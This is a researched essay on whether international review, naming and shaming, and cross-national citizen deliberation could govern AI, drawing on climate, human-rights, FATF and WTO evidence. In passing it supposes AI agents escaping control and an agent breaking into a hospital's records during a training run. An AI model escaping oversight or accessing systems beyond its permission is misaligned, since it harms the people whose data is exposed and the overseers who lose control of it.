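### A climate agreement played with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, turned the Paris climate agreement into a game for 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid all five players 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player €20. Each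 chip beyond 50 cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points.

At that stage, a student who gave up a red chip lost €1 and got back only 45 cents, from the 5-cent payment and a reduction in risk worth 40 cents. But giving up the chip was also worth 45 cents to each of the other four students, which brought the group's total benefit to €2.25. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which the enforcement school expects promises without penalties to fail.

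The students chose a group target, announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Most groups also graded their members on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but a bad grade carried no financial penalty. Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two stages, and some at the end.

Review raised ambitions more than contributions. Students who knew that grades would come after the pledges or at the end of the game proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than students without a review. Higher targets led to higher pledges, but none of the three kinds of review raised contributions by a statistically significant amount. Grading at the end came closest, with contributions 19 per cent higher than without review, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. With only about ten groups in each version of the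 game, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine.

The grades at the end also show a difficulty with reviewing pledges. If two students contributed the same number of chips but one had pledged five more than the other, that student's grade was about 0.8 worse. This is a reasonable way to treat a broken promise, but it gives a cautious player a reason to pledge less next time. The students played for money only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have learned to pledge less.

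The game left out much of what might make review work between states, such as journalists and voters. In other ways it made cooperation easier than it is between states, because the students had perfect information about one another's contributions and played in very small groups. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should keep pledge and review but add other measures.

### What voters make of foreign criticism

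A government may take a review seriously because of how its own voters might react, rather than other governments. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this in 2018 by asking 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 per cent. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the government had done nothing, had cut emissions by 5 per cent, or had kept its pledge in full. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

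| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a clear difference only when the government had kept part of its promise. Most people disapproved of doing nothing even without criticism, and few minded foreign complaints about a pledge that the government had honoured. Without criticism, a government that went from partial to full compliance would gain nine points of approval. If other countries criticised partial compliance but not full compliance, it would gain 31 points.

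A government can also reduce the damage by how it responds. In further experiments, a government criticised over a 5 per cent cut lost only 8 points instead of 22 if it apologised and promised to do more. Telling foreigners not to meddle was less effective, and the government still lost 16 points. Tingley and Tomz don't know how long an apology would keep working if the government did nothing afterwards.

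These figures are probably close to the most that criticism could achieve with this public. Everyone in the critical condition read the criticism, but many voters would never hear of it, and disapproving of a policy is much easier than changing one's vote over it. Republicans also responded less than Democrats, with criticism lowering approval of the 5 per cent cut by 15 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats.

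Governments' actual climate pledges resemble those in the laboratory poker game, in that governments pledge less than their shared goal requires and do less than they pledge. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. Most governments also submitted their pledges late. Only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for 2035 targets, though more than a hundred had submitted one by the climate conference that November.

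Still, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the forecast was for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Nobody knows how much of the improvement since then came from the agreement and how much from cheap solar panels and batteries. The United States faced no formal penalty when it left in January 2026. Adding penalties would cause other disagreements. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were most likely to see climate-related trade measures as legitimate. Other countries worried more that such measures would damage cooperation.

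### Criticism from friends and from rivals

The United Nations has reviewed the human rights record of every member since 2008 through the Universal Periodic Review. Each government presents a report on itself, and other governments have 140 minutes to make recommendations. The government under review must then publicly declare which ones it accepts. It is reviewed again some years later.

Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations in *The relational politics of shame* and found that governments were gentler with their friends. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it, and Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, Tunisians overthrew their president in a revolt against corruption and police abuse.

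But when friends did criticise a government, it was more likely to accept their recommendations. Terman and Voeten measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted at the UN. A government under review was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the critic was one standard deviation closer to it, and 8 points more likely if the recommendation was of the most demanding kind. It was also about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold it weapons. These comparisons control for the subject of the recommendation and how demanding it was.

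Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government expects criticism from rivals and can dismiss it. A friendly state risks a useful relationship by criticising the government, so its criticism is more likely to be sincere, and ignoring it could harm the government. Terman's later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, adds that criticism from adversaries often provokes the opposite of what they ask for. Tingley and Tomz found no such advantage for criticism from allies, but they measured the opinions of voters, who have less reason than diplomats to think about future arms sales.

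Governments don't always act on the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, the non-profit that collected the data, found that within about two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, against 19 per cent of the others. Acceptance therefore seems to be more than a formality. But governments presumably accept what they were already planning to do, and a friendly critic may know those plans, so the selection problem comes up here too.

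A study of how governments behaved after criticism is less encouraging. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and compares criticism by Amnesty International, two news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights with what each government did the following year. After criticism, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, although this result was statistically clear only in some versions of the analysis. Political violence rarely stopped. Torture and disappearances became slightly more common, by less than 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2 for each additional source of criticism.

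Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons. A government can change an election law more easily than it can control every police station. Some rulers may also give in to pressure to hold an election, then have opponents beaten to avoid losing it. Neither democracy nor ratification of human rights treaties made criticism more effective.

The increase in violence may partly reflect critics' choice of targets. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by using facts that attract criticism but shouldn't affect repression directly, such as the size of a country's armed forces. But for violence, these facts predicted criticism too poorly for the correction to be reliable. The study gives good reason to doubt that criticism reliably stops torture, but only weak evidence that it makes torture worse. Snyder (2019) reviews the wider research and finds that shaming has mixed effects on human rights and that support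 for relying on it is "at best tenuous".

### When banks supply the penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It sends experts to examine each country's laws and how well they work, then publishes lists of the countries with serious weaknesses. It can't fine anyone, but it asks its members to restrict financial dealings with the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea. Most countries on its lists face only closer monitoring.

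According to Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), banks and investors impose the penalty that the lists themselves do not. If they trust the lists, they may lend less to a listed country or charge it more, which gives its government a reason to comply. Morse found that listed countries passed adequate laws against terrorist financing faster than others. If Morse is right, review and penalties are less opposed than their supporters suggest, because a review can lead others to impose penalties for their own reasons.

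Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether being listed carries a financial penalty. In later work, they found no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks already consult many lists, which often conflict, and buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies, so a warning about a whole country adds little.

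Both findings could be true. Ministers may hurry a law through parliament because they expect being listed to scare off investors, even if investors hardly notice. In that case the threat works only as long as governments believe in it. It may also be better at getting laws passed than at getting them applied. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that many were still not applying them effectively.

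Ratings by a single powerful government can have a similar effect. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers by how hard they try to stop human trafficking. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries became more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, especially after a poor rating. The United States can withhold some aid from countries in the bottom tier, so reputation wasn't the only pressure. But countries also responded to being placed on the watch list, one step above the bottom, which brings no immediate sanction. The ratings aren't assigned at random, and American officials may press hardest where they expect to succeed, so the effect of the ratings themselves is hard to isolate.

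Officials seem to have responded more than the public did. *International rankings and public opinion* (Efrat and Yair, 2022) reports a survey experiment in Israel about the American anti-trafficking ratings. A demotion from the first tier to the second did not change Israelis' views, and a demotion to the third reduced their support for action against trafficking. Yet when the United States put Israel in the bottom tier in 2001, the Israeli government stepped up enforcement, and the country moved up a tier the next year. Unlike most survey respondents, ministers had to consider American aid and goodwill.

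### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Review worked best when a government could easily make the recommended change and outsiders could see it. Making trafficking a crime takes one vote in parliament, and anyone can read the law. Governments could respond to a review of AI with similar laws that require developers to report escaped agents or protect whistleblowers. These studies give little reason to think that criticism would make a government stop its leading developer's training run. That would be more like giving up the red chips, which students often kept even when they knew they would be graded by their classmates.

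A second condition was that the critic had something the target wanted. The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, and its AI companies want customers in allied countries. It would therefore find a complaint from the Dutch or Japanese government harder to dismiss than one from China. China would probably pay little attention to American criticism, but it might listen to developing countries that use its models and support it at the UN. A review in which the United States and China mainly criticised each other would be close to the worst design. But friendly governments have their own reasons to keep quiet, and one that relies on American models may prefer to congratulate their makers, as Tunisia's partners congratulated Tunisia.

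Foreign criticism influenced American voters most when a promise had been partly kept, and most AI promises are at least partly kept. But those voters could compare a 5 per cent cut with the 25 per cent pledged, and few AI promises allow such a simple comparison. In China, where the state controls the news, a foreign finding might never reach the public.

Market pressure might influence companies more than the governments that host them. A credible list of developers that had hidden incidents could affect which models hospitals and banks buy, or what insurers charge. Case-Ruchala and Nance's results suggest that to have this effect, the list would have to contain something buyers didn't already know, such as findings from inside the company. Buyers would also need an alternative. A bank that stops lending to one country can lend to another, but few developers offer frontier models. Investors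 may also reward a company for taking risks that put it ahead.

The small number of leading AI states could help, since they can watch one another more easily than 195 countries can. It also means that neither the United States nor China can be left out. In the poker game, only one of the 11 most successful groups had a free rider, which Barrett and Dannenberg defined as someone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage. The six least successful groups averaged between one and two free riders each, and other players cut their contributions after seeing what the free riders had done.

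Finally, reviewers need to watch for harm that moves elsewhere. When critics pressed rulers to hold elections, the rulers sometimes relied more on violence. A developer criticized for releasing risky models could instead keep them for internal use, where they may be just as dangerous and fewer outsiders would see them.

### A trade-style review for AI

People who design institutions for AI often borrow from the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mainly Chinese experts and companies led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, draws lessons from nuclear inspections, climate science and the WTO's dispute settlement system, which the group admires for its binding rulings. That system is one of the few strong enforcement systems that governments have agreed to, but a powerful state has disabled it. The United States has stopped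 the appointment of appeal judges, so since December 2019 a country that loses a case has usually been able to block the ruling by appealing.

The WTO's Trade Policy Review is less ambitious and has kept going. The WTO reviews the four largest traders, which include the United States and China, every three years, and smaller ones every five or seven. The government under review writes a report, and WTO staff write another. Other members then send questions, which the government answers in writing and at a meeting, and the WTO publishes the results. China's reviews have drawn more than a thousand written questions each. The rules forbid anyone to use the review to enforce obligations or settle disputes.

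For AI, the staff's report would probably be the most useful part to copy, because reviewers would not have to rely only on a government's account of itself. The timetable could depend on how much frontier computing power a country has, just as the WTO's depends on trade. The United States and China might have a review every six months, and a country without frontier developers every few years. The United States and China have both accepted this kind of questioning about subsidies and tariffs, so they already know the procedure. The ban on using the answers in disputes might also make governments franker about accidents.

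Trade reviewers, however, can start from published tariffs, customs records and laws. AI reviewers would need unpublished test results and incident logs from companies, and the UN's scientific panel, the closest existing body to a suitable staff, has no right to demand them. It is also hard to show that trade reviews have changed any government's trade policy. WTO reviews operate alongside binding rules, and at least until 2019 there were also judges who could rule on a breach. An AI review would have to begin with promises that are often too vague for reviewers to tell whether a state has broken them.

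## Whether people from different political cultures can reason together, and who answers them

Political theorists disagree about whether people without a shared civic culture can judge one another's reasons. Since 2007, researchers have partly tested this by asking people from different countries, or from hostile communities in one place, to discuss a common problem. A discussion can go well and still change nothing, so whether the participants reasoned together is a separate question from whether anyone in power answered them.

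| Deliberation | Who took part | Format and subject |
|---|---|---|
| Omagh, Northern Ireland, 2007 | 127 parents from both main communities | One day in person, on schools |
| EuroPolis, 2009 | 348 people from all 27 EU states | A weekend in Brussels, on migration and climate change |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | 68 hours online, on the climate and ecological crisis |
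| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | More than 6,000 people from 32 countries | Online, on bullying in virtual reality |
| Global Citizens' Assembly, 2026 | 105 people from about 60 countries and territories | 42 hours online, on food and climate |

### Arguing about migration through interpreters

EuroPolis was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. EuroPolis took place in May 2009, shortly before the European elections, and interpreters translated the discussions as people spoke.

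Critics had predicted that few ordinary people could both argue well and listen with respect. Many earlier studies could not settle this because they relied on participants' ratings of their own discussions, which tend to be flattering. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) instead scored recordings for whether speakers gave reasons, appealed to the common good and treated other positions with respect. They combined the scores using a method, also used by examiners, that allows for some standards being harder to meet than others.

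Some participants did well on every standard. People also changed their opinions more often when speakers gave reasons for their claims, which suggests that they weren't merely conforming to the group.

Gerber and colleagues single out an inequality between classes, with working-class participants less likely to contribute to a high standard of discussion. Every country has social classes, so a shared civic culture would not remove this problem. Theories about culture had given reasons to expect differences between regions. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had argued that people in parts of southern Europe treat admitting ignorance as a weakness, which would make them less open to persuasion. Surveys had also found that central and eastern Europeans trusted others less and took less part in civic life than western Europeans.

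The measure itself may explain part of the gap. It gives higher scores to orderly justification, which well-educated people practise at work, so someone who makes the same point through a story might score lower. An AI assembly that judged arguments this way could give more weight to engineers than to cleaners, even if the lottery had given both a seat.

EuroPolis was also an unusually favourable test. Bächtiger and Lindell, who compared thirteen of its discussion groups with other settings, say it may be a "best practice case" because the participants had so much support. The participants came from 27 countries, but all of these were democracies that already shared a parliament.

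### Catholics and Protestants discuss schools

The Deliberative Poll on education policy held in Omagh, Northern Ireland, on 27 January 2007 was a harder test of trust. A bomb had killed 29 people in the town in 1998, and most children in Northern Ireland still attend schools that are largely Catholic or largely Protestant. The poll was the first in a deeply divided society, according to Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland*. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) describes the worry that each side might hear the other's arguments as insincere cover for self-interest.

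Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland* reports that after one day of discussion, significantly more Catholic and Protestant parents thought members of the other community were "open to reason" and "trustworthy". Support for partnerships between neighbouring schools of different denominations also rose. But of the 565 parents who answered the first survey, 250 said they were willing to attend and only 127 came. Parents who spent a Saturday talking to the other community were probably friendlier towards it than those who stayed at home.

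Schools are also a more practical subject than the question that divides the two communities most, which is whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. *What happens when minipublics are held in a deeply divided place* compares a Northern Irish mini-public on this constitutional question with one on social policy. Participants rated the quality of the constitutional discussion more highly but were significantly less likely to report changing their minds. American and Chinese citizens could likewise have an excellent discussion about which country should lead in AI without changing their views.

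### Too polite to ask about the power station

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly used NASA population density data to choose 100 points on a world map. Local organisations then recruited people near each point, and 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the assembly using surveys, transcripts, direct observation and 48 interviews. Members learned a great deal, and 97 per cent of survey respondents called the experience very or quite valuable. But members exchanged reasons much less than the organisers had hoped.

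Many members treated the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitator as the teacher. Some paraphrased the briefing material when a facilitator asked what they thought. Experts appeared mostly in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them, although two experts took questions at one plenary session. One member from central Africa said they trusted only the experts and facilitators and would not accept an answer from anyone else in the group.

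Politeness was another obstacle. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal power station on the island where they lived, but kept quiet so as not to offend a Chinese member of the same group. The two apparently got on well, so the Chinese member never heard what the power station was doing to the island. Anyone holding others to account has to raise this kind of complaint.

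The members sometimes disagreed, for example about how fast to phase out coal. But Curato and colleagues found that the members hardly examined how making ecocide a crime, one of their main recommendations, would work in practice. Their opinions were also less varied than their nationalities. Few members questioned economic growth or doubted climate change, possibly because the briefing material didn't include such views. If the organisers left out the largest differences, agreement among people from many countries is weak evidence that cultures can settle their differences.

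The evaluation may make the assembly look somewhat worse than it was for the average member, because the interviewers focused on people from disadvantaged backgrounds. But the lead evaluator had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and so had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

The 2026 assembly reports much more agreement. It met in 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March and produced 22 "Calls to Action", according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson writes that each call won at least 85 per cent support, which is at least 90 of the 105 members if everyone voted. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the discussions, and people from livestock farming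 communities were among those who changed their minds.

Wilson is an officer of the Iswe Foundation, which helped organise the assembly, and there seems to be no independent evaluation yet. The shift is better evidence than the 85 per cent, because members who were just being polite would also vote for one another's proposals. But the shift doesn't show whether members persuaded one another or learned from the experts. A transcript in which a cattle farmer explains what changed their mind would be more informative than either figure.

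The assembly's timetable also limited who could argue with whom. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that members worked in groups set by time zone, with ways to share views between them. This spared members the middle-of-the-night meetings that had been a hardship in 2021. But a Colombian and an Indonesian would rarely have questioned each other directly, and the same would be true of American and Chinese members of an AI assembly that copied this design.

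### What gets lost in translation

In 2021 the members spoke at least thirteen languages, and 64 per cent of them needed a translator. English was the common language, so those who spoke it heard the experts and instructions directly. They seemed more confident to other members and appeared to dominate the conversation.

The quality of translation varied widely. Some members told stories from their own lives for several minutes, and the translator then gave the group one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that another member's translator was giving opinions the speaker had not expressed. Someone who gave an account through that translator would have been judged on the translator's views.

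Getting to a translator could be hard too. A woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to meet her translator in a village, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received $600, although taking part required far more of some than of others.

Simultaneous interpretation can promote listening and make discussions more inclusive, according to research by the sociologist Nicole Doerr, cited by Gerber and colleagues. EuroPolis had professional interpreters, while the 2021 assembly relied largely on local organisations, so skill and money may matter more than the number of languages. But even a perfect interpreter would have trouble with some words. At a 2026 workshop run by Connected by Data, participants objected that "citizen" has nationalist overtones in some places and can seem to exclude refugees.

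Machine translation would be much cheaper, but none of these deliberations tested it directly. In the forum Meta ran with Stanford, an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk, but participants met in small groups that shared a language. This is a sensible way to include thousands of people. It shows that groups in many countries can discuss the same question, but not that they can discuss it with one another.

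Software may be better than human mediators at drafting common positions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a system to write statements that a divided group could endorse. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, they report that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. All the participants lived in Britain, so the system didn't have to work across languages or political systems.

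Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreement. When contributions arrive in several languages, the summary often adopts the framing of the majority-language speakers. Suppose 900 people write in English that an AI system is too expensive, and 100 write in Swahili that it gives dangerous medical advice. A summary that groups both under "concerns about quality and access" would hide the complaint that most needs an answer. Weinberg suggests showing people how the system has classified their contributions so that they can correct it. This would be particularly important if a model made by one of the companies under discussion wrote the summary.

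People may also be reluctant to join discussions that use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as fact-checking, summarising and translating, and randomly attributed each task to a person or to AI. Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. An AI-run assembly on AI could therefore lose many of the people whose worries it most needs to hear. But respondents only read descriptions, and people who would otherwise have no interpreter might feel differently.

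### Who answered the members

None of the five deliberations in the table gave its members a right to a reply. Their results nevertheless had different fates.

The Omagh poll probably had the most lasting influence. Northern Ireland's education department had helped prepare the briefing materials, and in 2013 a group advising the education minister cited the poll as evidence that parents supported sharing between schools. Supporters also used it to argue for putting six Omagh schools on one site, a former army barracks. The project's director said that the poll had changed people's attitudes, and the site got planning permission in 2013. One school opened there in 2016, but the others were delayed for years. Newcastle University collected these examples to show the value of its own research, and some officials may have cited the poll because it supported what they already wanted. Still, the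 poll gave them evidence of local opinion on a question that a particular department had the power to decide.

British MPs have since tried a more direct approach. Ohio State University's *Connecting to Parliament* describes an event at which citizens discussed the Good Friday Agreement, Northern Ireland's 1998 peace settlement, with a parliamentary committee. Seventy per cent of participants thought the MPs were genuinely interested in their views. Trust in the committee rose by about 200 per cent, which could mean a rise from, say, 10 to 30 per cent of participants. Most participants, especially nationalists, remained sceptical of Parliament itself.

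The Global Assembly had prominent supporters but no equally prominent decision-maker to act on its recommendations. António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, endorsed it, and it secured places at five events in the restricted zone of the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. But its organisers assumed from the start that institutions would ignore its recommendations, and concentrated on proving that a global assembly was possible. The declaration that members presented in Glasgow was an unfinished draft with broad aims. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced policy, and one member from Western Asia told them that "the result remained the same."

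The 2026 assembly corrected some of these mistakes. It worked with Brazil's presidency of the previous climate summit, and its calls were more specific. One asks governments to use at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices, a request that a minister could accept or reject. In July, Community Organisers (2026) reported that the calls had been presented at London Climate Action Week.

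The next UN climate summit, held in Turkey in November, focused on food, farming and health on its first day but ended with little action on food systems (Gustin, 2026, *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems*). There seems to be no public record of a government formally answering the 22 calls. Their clear wording made a reply easier but did not oblige any government to give one.

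Some proposed citizens' assemblies never meet, so they produce no recommendations for anyone to answer. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Genome Editing* (*Science*, 2020), John Dryzek and colleagues called for a global assembly of at least 100 people on changing the genes of humans, animals and plants. Supporters organised a citizens' jury in Australia in 2021, and a separate jury of people with experience of genetic conditions met in Britain in 2022. But the global assembly does not appear to have met. A global assembly on AI could fail in a similar way, since many organisations can endorse such a plan without any of them funding it.

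Meta, by contrast, could afford to consult thousands of people and could act on their recommendations without asking a government. But the company chose the subject and had no duty to accept the recommendations or respond to them. It said the results would inform its work, which leaves outsiders unable to tell which decisions the forum changed.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford ran another forum, on AI chatbots, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted human-like chatbots and chatbots that draw on past conversations, as long as users know. Both questions concern product design, and a company risks little by putting them to the public. A forum on whether to release a dangerous model would better test a company's willingness to listen.

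The European Union has gone furthest in responding to proposals from citizens of many countries. In 2021 and 2022 its institutions convened 800 randomly chosen people for the Conference on the Future of Europe, after promising to follow up on the results. The European Commission responded in writing about six weeks after the final report. However, some proposals required changes to the EU's treaties, and governments did not take up the European Parliament's request to begin that process.

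The Commission then held a panel of about 150 citizens on food waste. It attached their recommendations to its July 2023 proposal for binding targets, which became law in 2025. The Commission had already announced in 2020 that it would propose such targets, so the panel may have strengthened the plan more than it changed it. Unlike participants in the climate assemblies, these citizens could still compare their recommendations with the Commission's proposal in a document that the Parliament and governments then had to vote on.

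### Citizens can change their minds, but diplomats have instructions

A member chosen by lottery can change their vote as soon as they hear a good argument, but a diplomat first has to persuade people at home who weren't in the room. A diplomat who gives way without permission may lose their job, and the government can disown the concession.

Officials have some advantages over citizens. They usually share a working language, know the subject and meet the same people for years, so most of the obstacles that Curato and colleagues found would hardly affect them. They are also less likely to keep quiet about a foreign power station if it is their job to object to it.

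Evidence from the EU suggests that officials can learn to reason together. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied the working groups in which national officials prepare decisions for the EU's ministers. According to Gerber and colleagues' summary, officials from the newer member states in central and eastern Europe deliberated less well than those from older members, but Naurin attributed this to inexperience with "the Brussels game" rather than to culture. If so, Chinese and American officials who reviewed each other's AI incidents every six months might improve with practice. But the title of Naurin's 2010 article, *Most Common When Least Important*, suggests that officials may reason most freely when their governments have little to lose.

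Suppose 50 Americans and 50 Chinese people, chosen by lottery, agree that a developer should stop a training run if its agent breaks into a hospital's records. Most of them would lose nothing if the run stopped. The two governments' delegates might find the case for stopping just as convincing, but each would also have to consider whether a pause would let the other country get ahead. The citizens' agreement would change that calculation only if it made voters or officials take the danger more seriously.

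The citizens' discussion could still help explain why the delegates disagreed. If the citizens understood one another's reasons and reached the same conclusion, while the diplomats remained deadlocked over the same evidence, differences in political culture would be an unlikely cause of the deadlock. The governments would more probably be divided by their interests, and would need inspections or mutual concessions more than help understanding each other. If the citizens also failed to agree, their discussion might show whether they disagreed about the facts, the meaning of the promise or the value of what the pause was meant to protect. That would work only if they had interpreters who conveyed what they actually said, briefings that included the strongest disagreements, and permission to criticize the power station bluntly.
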